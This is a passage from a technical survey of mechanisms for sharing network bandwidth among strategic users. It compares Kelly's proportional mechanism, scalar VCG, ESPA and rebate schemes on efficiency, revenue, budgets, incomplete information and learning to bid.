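Users know their payments in advance under Kelly's mechanism, but not under the α-proportional mechanism. Sanghavi and Hajek (2004), in *Optimal allocation of a divisible good to strategic buyers*, keep this feature by letting users name their payments, but allow the operator to divide the link in any way. For two users, they find a rule that guarantees 7/8 (0.875) of the greatest possible welfare, compared with 0.828 for Kelly's mechanism, and prove that no other rule of this kind can guarantee more. Their rule for larger groups guarantees 0.8737 with three users and 0.8735 with four, and their calculations suggest that the guarantee does not fall further with more users.

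The α-proportional mechanism guarantees more than 7/8 of the maximum total value if α is below about 0.3. This is consistent with the proof of the 7/8 limit, because a user's payment under the α-proportional mechanism depends on everyone's reports. An operator who wants users to know their bills before the link is divided therefore has to accept losing about an eighth of that value in the worst case. The operator also has to give up the uniform price, since users' shares are no longer proportional to their payments.

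Changing the charge instead of the shares does not help. Johari and Tsitsiklis report that Maheswaran and Basar (2004), in *Social welfare of selfish agents*, studied mechanisms that share the link in proportion to bids but charge a user who bids s an amount c(s), where c is convex. Kelly's mechanism, whose charge is linear, has the best worst-case guarantee in this class too. The charge has to be convex because a concave charge can leave a user with more than one best reply, as Maheswaran and Basar show in *On Revenue Generation When Auctioning Network Resources*.

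A convex charge makes large bidders pay more per unit, which can increase revenue when users differ greatly. In Maheswaran and Basar's example, two users have marginal values of a⁴(1 − x) and 1 − x. With a = 3, a linear charge gives the larger user 90 percent of the link and raises revenue of 0.81, while a charge of s³/3 gives it 75 percent and raises 1.31. The convex charge lowers the efficiency ratio from 0.992 to 0.943 and makes the larger user pay nine times as much per unit as the smaller one. If the users are identical, a linear charge raises the most revenue.

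The extra revenue disappears if users can bid under several names. The larger user would keep the same share and cut its payment from 1.27 to 0.32 by splitting its bid in two, and with enough names it would pay almost nothing. Users gain nothing by splitting bids under the α-proportional mechanism, because every name pays the same unit price, as in Kelly's mechanism.

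## Can scalar bids give full efficiency if users pay different prices?

Under the α-proportional mechanism, large users still reduce their bids a little, because buying more raises the price of everything they buy. Yang and Hajek, and independently Johari and Tsitsiklis, removed this incentive by letting users pay different unit prices. Each user still sends one number, which the operator uses to scale a surrogate valuation function, as in Kelly's mechanism. The operator then charges VCG payments calculated from the surrogates. Yang and Hajek call this the VCG-Kelly mechanism. Johari and Tsitsiklis allow a wider range of surrogates and capacity limits, and call their version scalar-strategy VCG, or scalar VCG for short.

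### Running VCG on surrogate functions

The operator announces an increasing, strictly concave function f, and each user r bids a number wᵣ. The operator treats wᵣf(xᵣ) as user r's valuation of rate xᵣ and chooses the rates that maximise the sum of these surrogate valuations. Each user pays the loss its presence causes the others, measured by their surrogate valuations.

If f is the logarithm, as in Kelly's mechanism, the users share a link of capacity 1 in proportion to their bids. In the two-user example, the equilibrium bids are 0.894 and 0.224, the same as those of price-taking users under Kelly's mechanism, so the split is the efficient 0.8 and 0.2. User 2's surrogate, 0.224 log x, equals −0.360 at user 2's rate of 0.2 and would equal 0 if user 2 had the whole link, so user 1 pays the difference, 0.360. User 1's surrogate equals −0.200 at a rate of 0.8, so user 2 pays 0.200.

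| | Bid | Rate | Payment | Unit price | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.894 | 0.8 | 0.360 | 0.45 | 1.429 |
| User 2 | 0.224 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 1.00 | 0.248 |

Under VCG-Kelly, user 1 no longer gains by bidding less. It pays w₂ log(W/w₂), where W is the sum of the bids, and a small increase in its bid buys extra rate at a price of W per unit. Under Kelly's mechanism, the same extra rate costs five times as much when user 1 has 80 percent of the link, so its best reply was to cut its bid to 0.317. Under VCG-Kelly, that bid would lower its payoff from 1.429 to 1.334.

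W is also the shadow price that the operator calculates from the surrogates. Each user therefore does best to buy until its marginal value equals this shadow price, as a price taker would, even though it knows that its bid affects the price.

### Why an efficient equilibrium always exists

Take an efficient allocation x on a single link with shadow price μ. Let each user with a positive rate bid

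wᵣ = μ/f′(xᵣ),

and let the others bid zero. Every active user's surrogate then has slope μ at its efficient rate. Since the surrogates are concave, these equal slopes mean that x maximises their sum, so the operator chooses x.

No user can gain by changing its bid. As in the proof for full VCG, user r's payoff is its true value plus the others' surrogate values, minus an amount it cannot influence. User r's true marginal value at x is also μ, or at most μ if its rate is zero. So x maximises the sum of user r's true value and the others' surrogate values, and no bid can lead to an allocation that user r would prefer. The same argument works on a network, with μ replaced by the sum of the shadow prices along the user's route.

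The proof requires the surrogates to be strictly concave, so that the operator has only one best allocation to choose. It also requires that a user can give its surrogate any positive slope at any rate by choosing a suitable bid. The surrogates need not resemble the users' true functions.

One number is enough because a user only needs to steer the operator to one allocation. Once the others have bid, some rate is best for user r, and the user can get it by choosing the bid that makes the slope of its surrogate valuation function at that rate equal to its true marginal value. Sending its whole valuation function would not get the user a better result.

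### What one number leaves out

The bid describes a user's valuation correctly at only one point. User 2's surrogate and its true function both have a slope of 1.118 at a rate of 0.2, but at a rate of 1 the surrogate's slope is 0.224 and the true slope is 0.5. Going from 0.2 to the whole link would be worth 0.553 to user 2, but the gain computed from the surrogate is only 0.360, so user 1 pays less than the actual loss it causes.

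Users no longer have a dominant strategy, because the point at which a user should match slopes depends on the other bids. User 2's best bid is 0.339 if user 1 bids 0.4, 0.224 if user 1 bids 0.894, and 0.118 if user 1 bids 2. Users therefore have to find the equilibrium somehow, whereas under VCG each can report honestly without thinking about the others.

A user who misjudges the others can also lose money. If user 1 bids 0.894 and user 2 bids 5, user 1 pays 0.823 for a rate worth 0.779. An honest user never loses under VCG, but under scalar VCG users are sure not to lose only at an equilibrium, where none could do better by bidding zero and paying nothing.

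Reporting truthfully is again a dominant strategy if every user's true valuation function has the same shape as the surrogate, as when users with functions of the form a√x report only a. The payments are then the same as in full VCG.

### How the surrogate's shape sets revenue

The operator can choose the surrogate's shape without changing the efficient equilibrium allocation. Yang and Hajek use the family behind the α-proportional mechanism, f(x) = x^(1−α)/(1 − α), or log x when α = 1, but allow any positive α. In the two-user example, the payments are:

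| α | User 1 pays | User 2 pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.809 | 0.221 | 1.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.553 | 0.211 | 0.764 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.200 | 0.559 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.086 | 0.111 |

When α is close to 0, the surrogates are almost straight lines. Extra bandwidth then appears to be worth nearly 1.118 per unit to user 2, up to the whole link, so user 1 pays nearly the full shadow price for the bandwidth it takes. When α is large, the surrogates level off just beyond the equilibrium rates. Each user then appears to have little use for more bandwidth, so the other pays little for the bandwidth it takes.

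If enough users compete for every link, revenue approaches zero as α grows and approaches the full shadow-price value of the network as α falls to 0. An operator could cover a cost between these limits with some α, but would need to know the users' valuations to choose that α in advance.

Extreme values of α make bidding awkward. With α = 10, the equilibrium bids are 0.12 and about 0.0000001, and a user would have to raise its bid roughly a thousandfold to double the ratio of its share to the other user's. With α = 0.01, the two bids differ by only 1.4 percent, so a small error in either bid shifts a large part of the link's capacity between the users.

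This freedom does not contradict revenue equivalence, the theorem that every efficient mechanism earns the same revenue on average. The theorem applies to users who know only the probabilities of one another's valuations. At a Nash equilibrium, each user's bid is a best reply to the bids the others actually make.

No efficient mechanism is guaranteed to earn more than the shadow-price value. *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation* (Yang and Hajek, 2006) considers mechanisms that have an efficient equilibrium for every set of valuation functions and let users stay out for free. It proves that such a mechanism always has an efficient equilibrium at which nobody pays noticeably more than the shadow price per unit. The reason is that each user's function can be replaced with an almost straight one that has the same slope at the efficient rate, without changing the efficient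 allocation. Imaginary users with these functions value their bandwidth at barely more than the shadow price per unit, and they will not pay more than their bandwidth is worth to them. Their equilibrium bids are also an equilibrium for the real users, who would gain less from a higher rate and lose more from a lower one than the imaginary users would.

### One bid for a whole route

Kelly's mechanism can lose almost all welfare on a network when users make one bid per route, because each local user relies on the others to outbid the long-route user. VCG payments remove this incentive to free-ride.

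In the earlier example of two links in a row, the long-route user has value 2√x and each local user has value √x. With logarithmic surrogates, the equilibrium bids are 0.707 for the long route and 0.354 for each local user, and everyone gets the efficient rate of 0.5. If the first local user left, the long-route user's surrogate value would rise by 0.203 and the second local user's would fall by 0.143. The first local user pays only the difference, 0.060, because its bid holds back the long-route user and so leaves more bandwidth for the second local user.

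Johari and Tsitsiklis extend the result to users with several routes. Such a user still sends one number if it cares only about its total rate. If its value depends on several quantities separately, it has to send one number for each.

### When one user bluffs and the rest concede

An efficient equilibrium always exists but, as under full VCG, there may also be inefficient ones. In the earlier example, where users 1 and 2 value bandwidth at 2 and 1 per unit, suppose the surrogates are logarithmic. If user 2 bids 2 and user 1 bids nothing, user 2 gets the whole link for free. User 1 stays out because any bandwidth would cost it at least 2 per unit, which is no less than its value. Welfare is then 1 instead of 2.

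On a network, this can happen even if no one exaggerates. In the earlier row of 100 links, the long-route user values bandwidth at 10 per unit, each local user values it at 1, and the greatest possible welfare is 100. Suppose the long-route user bids 10 and everyone else bids nothing. The long-route user's surrogate, 10 log x, has a slope of 10 at a rate of 1, which matches the user's true marginal value. A local user who entered alone would have to pay at least 10 per unit for bandwidth worth 1 per unit, so none enters. The local users could outbid the long-route user together, but welfare at this equilibrium is only 10.

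These equilibria cannot occur on a single link if at least two users have unlimited marginal value at a rate of zero, as both users in the running example do. Yang and Hajek call such users "unbluffable", because they want some bandwidth at any price. Two such users both get some bandwidth at any equilibrium. Each one's best reply makes its true marginal value equal to the slope of the other's surrogate. The operator's allocation makes the two surrogate slopes equal, so the true marginal values are equal too. Any other user faces the same shadow price, so the whole allocation is efficient.

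Having only one user who cannot be bluffed out of the link does not guarantee full efficiency. If user 1's value is √x and user 2's is x, the efficient allocation gives user 1 a quarter of the link, and welfare is 1.25. But user 1 can bid 1 and keep user 2 out, which reduces welfare to 1.

Scalar bids do better here than whole utility functions. The running example had a bluff equilibrium under full VCG because user 1 could report no interest in bandwidth beyond 0.01. User 1 cannot report this with a logarithmic surrogate, because its slope is positive at every rate.

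For networks, Yang and Hajek assume that every link has two unbluffable users who need only that link. Johari and Tsitsiklis give a weaker condition: if any user's rate changes slightly, the other active users must be able to adjust theirs to keep every full link full. The two links in a row meet this condition with only one local user each. If the first local user gives up a little bandwidth, the long-route user can take it, and the second local user can make room. The bad equilibrium on 100 links fails the condition because, when one local user enters, the other active users can make room only by leaving spare capacity on the other 99 links.

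### Adding small fictitious bidders

To make up for weak competition, Yang and Hajek propose that the operator add two fictitious users to each link, each with value ε log x for a small ε. These users always want some bandwidth, so every equilibrium is efficient for the enlarged set of users. The inefficiency for the real users vanishes as ε goes to zero. On the single link where users value bandwidth at 2 and 1 per unit, ε = 0.01 gives the first user 0.99 of the link and the fictitious users the rest, so the real users' welfare is 1.98.

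On the row of 100 links, the fictitious users give each link its own price. If the long-route user again bids 10 and gets almost all the bandwidth, its price is about 10 per unit, the sum of 100 link prices of about 0.1 each. A local user can buy bandwidth on its own link for about 0.1 per unit, so it bids.

The remedy depends on users responding to very small gains. On the single link with ε = 0.01 and logarithmic surrogates, user 2's best bid is 0.98 if user 1 bids nothing. Lowering its bid from 2 to 0.98 would raise user 2's payoff only from 0.898 to 0.902, and would let user 1 enter, after which user 2 could lose everything. A user who thinks one step ahead may prefer to keep bluffing with a bid of 2, although that is not a Nash equilibrium.

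Adding fictitious users can also raise a lot of money. In the earlier example, two links earned nothing under VCG when the two short users and the long user all valued bandwidth at 1 per unit. With ε = 0.01 and surrogates with α = 0.01, each short user gets 0.98 of its link and pays 0.951, so the operator collects 1.90. Almost all of this compensates for an imaginary loss, because the surrogates assign the fictitious users a value of almost 1 per unit for the whole link. Real users might see little difference between this and false bids placed by the seller.

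### ESPA payments

Maheswaran and Basar (2006), in *Efficient signal proportional allocation (ESPA) mechanisms*, start from the allocation rule instead of the surrogates. Users share the link in proportion to their bids, as under Kelly's mechanism, but do not pay what they bid. Let B be the sum of all bids and B₋ᵣ the sum without user r's. On a link of capacity 1, user r pays

B₋ᵣ × (the area under g(t)/t² from t = B₋ᵣ to t = B),

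where g is an increasing function that the operator chooses. The idea goes back to Maheswaran's thesis, *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Agent-Mediated Resource Allocation* (2003).

The formula gives every user the same marginal price for bandwidth. If user r raises its bid slightly, its rate increases by B₋ᵣ/B² per unit of bid and its payment by B₋ᵣg(B)/B². Dividing the payment increase by the rate increase gives a price of g(B) per unit of extra bandwidth, which is the same for every user. At an equilibrium, all users with positive rates therefore have the same marginal value, so the allocation is efficient if no one has stayed out because of other users' misleading bids.

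With g(t) = t, the payments are those of VCG-Kelly with logarithmic surrogates. With g(t) = t², user r pays its own bid times the sum of the others' bids. In the two-user example, the bids are 0.846 and 0.211, and each user pays the product of the two bids, 0.179. VCG-Kelly with α = 2 gives the same payments. Johari and Tsitsiklis show that every ESPA mechanism is equivalent to scalar VCG with a suitable surrogate.

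Yang and Hajek also prove a partial converse. Suppose a mechanism divides a link in proportion to one-number bids and has a single equilibrium, which is efficient, whenever every user is unbluffable. Then, under some further regularity conditions, its payments must follow a slightly more general version of the ESPA formula, in which the cost of extra bandwidth may depend on the individual bids as well as their sum.

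Under ESPA, the user with the larger rate always pays less per unit. This volume discount discourages users from splitting their bids between false names. With logarithmic surrogates, user 1 would pay 0.685 instead of 0.360 if it bid under two names. But the discount also gives small users a reason to buy together under one name. Caragiannis and colleagues object to the unequal prices for reasons of fairness and regulation, and to the complexity of the payment rule.

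They also list ESPA's worst equilibrium as fully efficient and scalar VCG's worst equilibrium as having an efficiency ratio of zero, even though ESPA is a special case of scalar VCG. The results differ because Maheswaran and Basar assume a small reserve bid by the seller, which rules out bluffs and leaves a loss that vanishes as the reserve bid shrinks. Without either a reserve bid or two unbluffable users, ESPA has the same bluff equilibria as other scalar VCG mechanisms.

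### Naming a price and a quantity

In the mechanism from Nemo Semret's 1999 thesis, each user submits two numbers, a unit price and the largest quantity it wants at that price. A user who bids price p and quantity q in effect reports a valuation function that rises by p per unit up to q and then stays flat. The operator serves the highest prices first and charges each user for what the others lose. According to Johari and Tsitsiklis, Semret showed that an approximately efficient equilibrium exists, but did not establish when all equilibria are efficient. Dimakis, Jain and Walrand later obtained a fully efficient equilibrium with a similar mechanism.

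In the two-user example, user 1 can ask for 0.8 and user 2 for 0.2, both at a price of 1.118 per unit. Neither gains by asking for more, since the extra bandwidth would cost 1.118 per unit and be worth less than that to the user. This equilibrium is efficient, but the operator collects nothing because neither user's request takes away bandwidth the other asked for.

The second number also makes bluffing possible again. Suppose user 1 asks for 0.01 at a price of 20, and user 2 asks for 0.99 at a price of 10. Both requests fit on the link, so both users pay nothing. User 1 would have to pay 10 per unit for more bandwidth, which is worth at most 10 per unit to it. Welfare is 1.195, as in the similar equilibrium under full VCG, even though both users are unbluffable.

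Prices and quantities can be used in a different way to give everyone the same price. Yang and Hajek describe a mechanism in which each user names one number, users share the link in proportion to these numbers, and one user also names a unit price p for the others. In the two-user example, let user 2 be the one who names p. User 1 pays p per unit, and user 2 pays

w₁ + (p − w₁)²

per unit. User 2 cannot affect w₁, so it minimises its own price by setting p = w₁. Neither user can then lower its own price by asking for less bandwidth, so both buy until their marginal value equals the price. At the equilibrium, p = w₁ = 1.118 and w₂ = 0.280, the split is efficient, and revenue is 1.118.

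If every user is unbluffable, this equilibrium is the only one. With n users, the mechanism needs n + 1 numbers, and Yang and Hajek cite Reiter and Reichelstein for the result that charging everyone the shadow price requires at least that many. But users pay equal prices only at the equilibrium, and one user has to do a job the others don't. In another version, two users name prices and everyone pays the higher one, so the price is uniform whatever the users bid.

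Giving users more freedom in how they bid can greatly reduce welfare when they all face the same price. Johari and Tsitsiklis consider a market in which users may submit any demand curve and the operator picks the price that clears the market. Almost any feasible allocation can then be a Nash equilibrium, so welfare can be arbitrarily low. Restricting users to Kelly's one-number demand curves guarantees at least 75 percent of the maximum welfare.

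### Returning the money with scalar bids

If the users own the network, they may want the payments back. Choosing a large α makes revenue small in a given case, but *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids* (Thirumulanathan, Vinay and colleagues, 2016) points out that for any fixed surrogate, revenue can still be arbitrarily large if users' valuations are large enough. The paper therefore adds rebates. Each user's rebate depends only on the other users' bids, as in Cavallo's rule, so the efficient equilibrium remains.

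An earlier design by Chorppath, Bhashyam and Sundaresan, in *Almost Budget-balanced Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Resources*, assumes that all valuation functions have the form θf(x), where the operator knows f. Under this assumption, honesty is a dominant strategy. In simulations with f(x) = log(1 + x), worst-case VCG payments approach the users' total welfare as the number of users grows, while the part of the payments left after rebates shrinks.

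With scalar bids and unknown functions, it becomes hard for the operator to ensure that no user is worse off for taking part, because this depends on true valuations that the operator never learns. Thirumulanathan and colleagues show that when rebates are weighted sums of the others' bids, ranked from highest to lowest, a condition on the weights alone is enough. The highest of the others' bids must have a weight of zero, and the running total of the remaining weights, added in order, must never be negative.

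With three users, each rebate is therefore a constant times the lower of the other two bids. If the surrogates have the form w√x, the largest constant that never requires a subsidy is about 0.26. In the earlier three-user example, with functions 2√x, √x and √x, this rule gives each user a rebate of 0.260. The rebates return 79 percent of the 0.987 collected, compared with 71 percent under Cavallo's rule.

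For larger groups, Thirumulanathan and colleagues compute the weights numerically. They minimise the worst-case ratio of leftover money to total surrogate value, using surrogate value because the operator does not know true welfare. In their simulations, this ratio falls as users join but stays nearly constant without rebates. They acknowledge that choosing α close to 1 makes the ratio small mainly by increasing the surrogate value, not by reducing the leftover money. Their method also excludes logarithmic surrogates, because it requires a surrogate value of zero at a rate of zero.

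There appears to be no known scalar-bid mechanism that returns all the money users pay at an efficient equilibrium. Kakhbod and Teneketzis achieve this by having each user submit two numbers, but away from equilibrium their mechanism may allocate more bandwidth than the link has. A modification by Sinha and Anastasopoulos avoids that problem but requires four numbers from each user.

### The mechanisms compared

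The last two columns of this table give the lowest efficiency ratio over all valuation functions that meet the usual assumptions, first for the best equilibrium in each case and then for the worst. Users anticipate their effect on the price.

| Mechanism | Bid size | Unit price | Solution concept | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Whole function | Differs | Dominant strategy | 1 | 0 |
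| Kelly, single link | One number | Uniform | Nash | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| α-proportional, α = 1/4 | One number | Uniform | Nash | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Scalar VCG, including VCG-Kelly | One number | Differs | Nash | 1 | 0, or 1 with two unbluffable users per link |
| ESPA, single link | One number | Differs | Nash | 1 | 0, or close to 1 with a small reserve bid |
| Scalar VCG with rebates, single link | One number | Differs | Nash | 1 | 0, or 1 with two unbluffable users |
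| Price and quantity, VCG payments | Two numbers | Differs | Nash | 1 | 0 |
| One user names the price, all users unbluffable | One number, plus one price | Uniform at equilibrium | Nash | 1 | 1 |

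## Do the guarantees survive budgets, uncertainty and learning?

The guarantees for price-anticipating users, except those of full VCG, hold at a Nash equilibrium. In the two-user example, the equilibrium bids under Kelly's mechanism are 0.303 and 0.191. User 1 would have to know user 2's valuation function to work out its bid of 0.303 in advance. Otherwise, it can only check afterwards, from the price, whether another bid would have been better.

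When users are uncertain about each other's valuations, economists can model each user as bidding according to what the others' valuations are likely to be, or they can study users who bid repeatedly and adjust. Budgets raise a separate problem, because a user who runs out of money cannot bid what bandwidth is worth to it.

### Bidding without knowing the others' valuations

Suppose everyone knows that user 1's valuation function is 2√x, but only user 2 knows whether its own is √x or 2√x, which are equally likely. User 1 has to choose one bid for both cases. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each user's bid maximises its expected payoff, given its own valuation function and the probabilities of the others'. Here user 1 bids 0.326, while user 2 bids 0.192 if its function is √x and 0.348 if it is 2√x. If user 1 had known user 2's function, it would have bid 0.303 in the first case and 0.354 in the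 second. Expected welfare is 99.2 percent of the maximum, slightly more than the 99.1 percent that the users would reach with full knowledge.

Uncertainty could do more harm in other cases. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) gave the first guarantee for Kelly's mechanism under incomplete information, a fraction 2 − √3, or about 26.8 percent, of the greatest expected welfare. *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* (Caragiannis and Voudouris, 2014) raised it to 50 percent for a single link, assuming that users' valuation functions are concave and independent of one another.

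Their proof considers one alternative bid for each user. Let the link have capacity 1, let z be the user's expected share in the efficient allocation, and let B be the expected total of the other users' bids. If the others bid exactly B, a bid of zB would get the user z/(1 + z) of the link, which is at least half of z. With a concave function that is never negative, half the rate is worth at least half as much. The bid zB would therefore bring a payoff of at least

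½U(z) − zB.

Caragiannis and Voudouris show that this still holds when the others' total varies around B. At an equilibrium, the user's actual expected payoff must be at least as high. The efficient shares add up to 1, so adding these inequalities over all users shows that total payoffs are at least half of the greatest possible welfare, minus the expected total of all bids. Welfare equals payoffs plus payments, so it is at least half of the greatest possible.

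Independence keeps B the same whatever the user's valuation function is. If high valuations tended to occur together, a user with a high valuation would expect higher bids from the others, and the proof would fail.

The worst case for a single link under uncertainty lies between 50 and 75 percent, because games without uncertainty are a special case. Caragiannis and Voudouris leave the exact figure open, but they show that this method of proof cannot improve on 50 percent. They also prove that users never randomise their bids at an equilibrium on a single link, so the 75 percent bound for known valuations does not need to account for random bids separately.

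### When bids move together

Users who respond to the same past prices may end up with correlated bids, even if they never communicate. A pattern of bids is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no user would gain on average by replacing its own bids with one fixed bid. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, and so do many patterns in which the bids keep changing.

The 50 percent guarantee also covers coarse correlated equilibria when valuations are known, because the proof compares a user's payoff with the payoff from a single fixed bid. The proof no longer works if bids are correlated and valuations are unknown, and Caragiannis and Voudouris give an example with an efficiency ratio of 0.7154. The 75 percent bound therefore does not extend to every kind of equilibrium.

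For a user learning to bid over repeated rounds, regret is the payoff it would have received by making the best fixed bid in every round, minus the payoff it did receive. If every user's average regret tends to zero, the pattern of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Long-run average welfare is then at least half of the maximum, even if the bids never settle.

### Uncertainty about which link is busy

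The 75 percent bound holds on a network where users bid separately for each link and know one another's valuations. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang, 2015) shows that the bound can fail when users have incomplete information.

In their example, applied to 100 links in a row, a long-route user needs every link and values rate x at x. A local user needs one link and values rate x at 0.1x. The long-route user knows all this except which link the local user needs. At equilibrium, the long-route user bids 0.00083 on every link, or 0.083 in total, and the local user bids 0.0083 on its one link. The long-route user gets only 1/11 of that link, which limits its rate to 1/11 even though it has the other 99 links to itself. Welfare is 0.18, compared with 1 if the long-route user had the whole route.

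To send faster, the long-route user would have to raise all 100 bids, and 99 of the increases would buy nothing. If it knew which link its rival was using, it could concentrate its money there and get 10/11 of that link, and welfare would be 0.92. With m links and a local user who values bandwidth at 1/√m per unit, the efficiency ratio is 2/(√m + 1), which tends to zero as the route gets longer.

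Valuations are subadditive if two bundles of bandwidth together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. This holds for a user who can send over either of two parallel links, with diminishing returns to total rate, but not for a user who needs both links, since each is worthless alone. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that when valuations are subadditive, welfare is at least 50 percent of the maximum at both Bayes-Nash and coarse correlated equilibria, for any number of links. No higher percentage can be guaranteed for this class of valuations.

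In a related result, Syrgkanis and Tardos conclude that when different operators run mechanisms side by side, their guarantee for each mechanism carries over to the whole group if the mechanisms' goods are not complements for any user. Links run by different companies may meet this condition when they are alternatives to one another, but not when they are consecutive parts of a route.

### Measuring welfare when money is limited

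A budget limits what a user can pay, however much it values the bandwidth. Suppose two users share a one-unit link. User 1 values bandwidth at 100 per unit but has only 0.01 to spend, while user 2 values it at 1 per unit and has plenty of money. Under Kelly's mechanism, user 1 bids its whole 0.01, user 2 bids 0.09, and user 1 gets a tenth of the link. Welfare is 10.9, whereas giving user 1 the whole link would produce 100. With a smaller budget, user 1 would get less, so no positive share of the greatest welfare is guaranteed.

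Researchers therefore use liquid welfare, which counts each user's value only up to their budget. Syrgkanis and Tardos call the same measure effective welfare. In the example, user 1 contributes 0.01 and user 2 contributes 0.9, so liquid welfare is 0.91. The maximum is 1.01, reached when user 1 gets a ten-thousandth of the link and user 2 gets the rest. The efficiency ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.90, but only because the measure leaves out most of what the bandwidth is worth to user 1. If user 1 were a hospital with an urgent need and little cash, liquid welfare would not reflect its loss from getting too little bandwidth.

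Under VCG, a budget can also prevent a user from reporting honestly. In the two-user example, an honest report leads to a charge of 0.553 for user 1, which it cannot pay if its budget is 0.4. Among reports of the form a√x, its best affordable choice is 1.33√x instead of the honest 2√x, which gets it 0.64 of the link for exactly 0.4. The best choice depends on what user 2 reports, so user 1 no longer has a dominant strategy.

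### What Kelly's mechanism guarantees with budgets

Caragiannis and Voudouris (2017) prove in *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* that liquid welfare at a Nash equilibrium of Kelly's mechanism is at least half of the maximum. Their result covers a single link and concave valuation functions, and no higher guarantee is possible for this mechanism.

They first show which cases are the worst. One user has no budget limit and a linear valuation function. Each of the others spends its whole budget and already has a value equal to that budget before it receives any bandwidth. (A function that rises steeply over the first sliver of bandwidth has almost the same effect.) Let s be the first user's bid and B the total of the others' bids. The equilibrium condition makes the first user's marginal value (s + B)²/B. Liquid welfare is

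B + s(s + B)/B,

while giving the first user the whole link would produce

B + (s + B)²/B.

Dividing the first expression by the second gives

(B² + sB + s²)/(2B² + 2sB + s²).

This is always more than half, and approaches half when s is small compared with B. The users with budgets then take almost the whole link, although a very small share of it would have given them value equal to their budgets.

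A two-user example from the 2014 paper comes close to this limit. User 1 values bandwidth at 1 per unit and can spend at most 0.0098. User 2 values it at 0.01 per unit and has no spending limit. User 1 buys 99 percent of the link, although 1 percent would have been enough for its value to reach its budget. Liquid welfare is 0.0099, compared with a maximum of 0.0197.

The known guarantees are lower when users are also uncertain about one another. Caragiannis and Voudouris proved in 2014 that liquid welfare is at least 36 percent of the maximum at Bayes-Nash and coarse correlated equilibria, and Christodoulou and colleagues raised this bound to 38 percent.

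| Users' knowledge and bids | Budgets | Links and valuations | Guarantee for Kelly's mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, valuations known | No | One link, concave | 75% (exact) |
| Bayes-Nash, independent valuations | No | One link, concave | At least 50% |
| Bayes-Nash, independent valuations | No | Several links, concave | None |
| Bayes-Nash, independent valuations | No | Several links, subadditive | 50% (exact) |
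| Coarse correlated, valuations known | No | One link, concave | At least 50% |
| Nash, valuations known | Yes | One link, concave | 50% of liquid welfare (exact) |
| Bayes-Nash, independent valuations and budgets | Yes | One link, concave | At least 38% of liquid welfare |

### Why other mechanisms cannot do much better

Scalar VCG and ESPA have fully efficient equilibria when users have no budgets. Once users have budgets, no mechanism that takes one number from each user can guarantee more than n/(2n − 1) of the greatest liquid welfare for n users, which is two thirds for two users and close to half for many. Caragiannis and Voudouris prove this for mechanisms that meet mild conditions, such as treating users who send the same number alike.

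The proof for two users starts by supposing that both value rate x at x, neither has a budget limit, and the mechanism has an equilibrium in which they share the link equally. Change user 2's valuation to 0.5 + x and give it a budget of 0.5. The extra 0.5 does not depend on user 2's rate, so it does not affect which bid is best. User 2 can also afford its old payment, which was at most 0.5, the value of its half of the link. The old bids are therefore still an equilibrium. Liquid welfare is 0.5 from each user, or 1 in total. Giving user 1 the whole link would raise the total to 1.5, with 1 from user 1 and still 0.5 from user 2. The bids are the same in both situations, so the operator cannot tell them apart.

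Budgets also change how the mechanisms rank. Sanghavi and Hajek's rule has a better guarantee than Kelly's mechanism when users have no budgets, but with budgets it guarantees only a third of the greatest liquid welfare, compared with half for Kelly's. Caragiannis and Voudouris design two better mechanisms for exactly two users. One charges users what they bid and guarantees 56 percent. The other uses a different payment rule and guarantees 65 percent, close to the limit of two thirds. Caragiannis and colleagues leave the α-proportional mechanism's guarantee with budgets to future work.

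### Three ways of learning to bid

Bounds on equilibria do not show how users would reach one. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* studies users who bid repeatedly in Kelly's mechanism, each knowing its own valuation function and the total of the others' past bids. User r values a share x of the link at aᵣ log x + dᵣ, a form that arises when operators share wireless capacity. This function falls without limit as x approaches zero, so the 75 percent bound does not apply. The results concern whether bids converge to the unique equilibrium, not how efficient that equilibrium is.

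The paper considers three main rules for updating a bid:

- **Best response.** The user makes the bid that would have been best against the others' bids in the previous round.
- **Online gradient descent.** The user works out whether a slightly higher or lower bid would have increased its last payoff, and moves its bid some way in that direction.
- **Dual averaging.** The user adds up these signals from all past rounds and sets its bid in proportion to the total.

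With logarithmic valuations, best response has a simple formula. If the others bid s in total, the best bid is

(√(s² + 4aᵣs) − s)/2.

Suppose two users have a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, and both start with bids of 0.1. They bid 0.400 and 0.270 in the first round, then 0.612 and 0.463 in the second. After five rounds they bid 0.820 and 0.580, close to the equilibrium bids of 0.828 and 0.586.

The paper proves a convergence result for each rule, provided all users follow the same one, though their values of aᵣ and dᵣ may differ. For gradient descent, the result also holds with another function in place of the logarithm, as long as all users share its shape and the game meets a condition that makes the equilibrium unique. The adjustments must shrink over time, but not too fast. Adjustments proportional to 1/t work, where t is the number of rounds so far, but the common choice of 1/√t shrinks too slowly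 for the proof.

The result for dual averaging is weaker. A measure of the distance from equilibrium, averaged over T rounds, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but bids can still be far from equilibrium in occasional rounds. The bound also gets worse as the smallest permitted bid falls, because a user with almost no bandwidth reacts very strongly to small changes.

Best response converges fast, but the proof requires a substantial minimum bid. If the operator sets no capacity aside, the minimum must exceed about 0.12 times the largest aᵣ with two users, 0.16 times with ten and 0.08 times with a hundred. For ten identical users, this threshold is 18 percent of the equilibrium bid.

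In simulations, best response converged even without such a high minimum. With ten identical users, each with aᵣ = 100, the proof would require a minimum bid of about 16, but the simulations used a minimum of 1. The table gives the number of rounds, out of 3,000, that the bids took to come extremely close to equilibrium:

| Rule followed by all ten users | Identical valuations | Very different valuations |
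|---|---|---|
| Best response | 7 | 8 |
| Gradient descent, shrinking steps | 19 | 533 |
| Gradient descent, fixed steps | 240 | 185 |
| Dual averaging, fixed steps | 311 | 253 |
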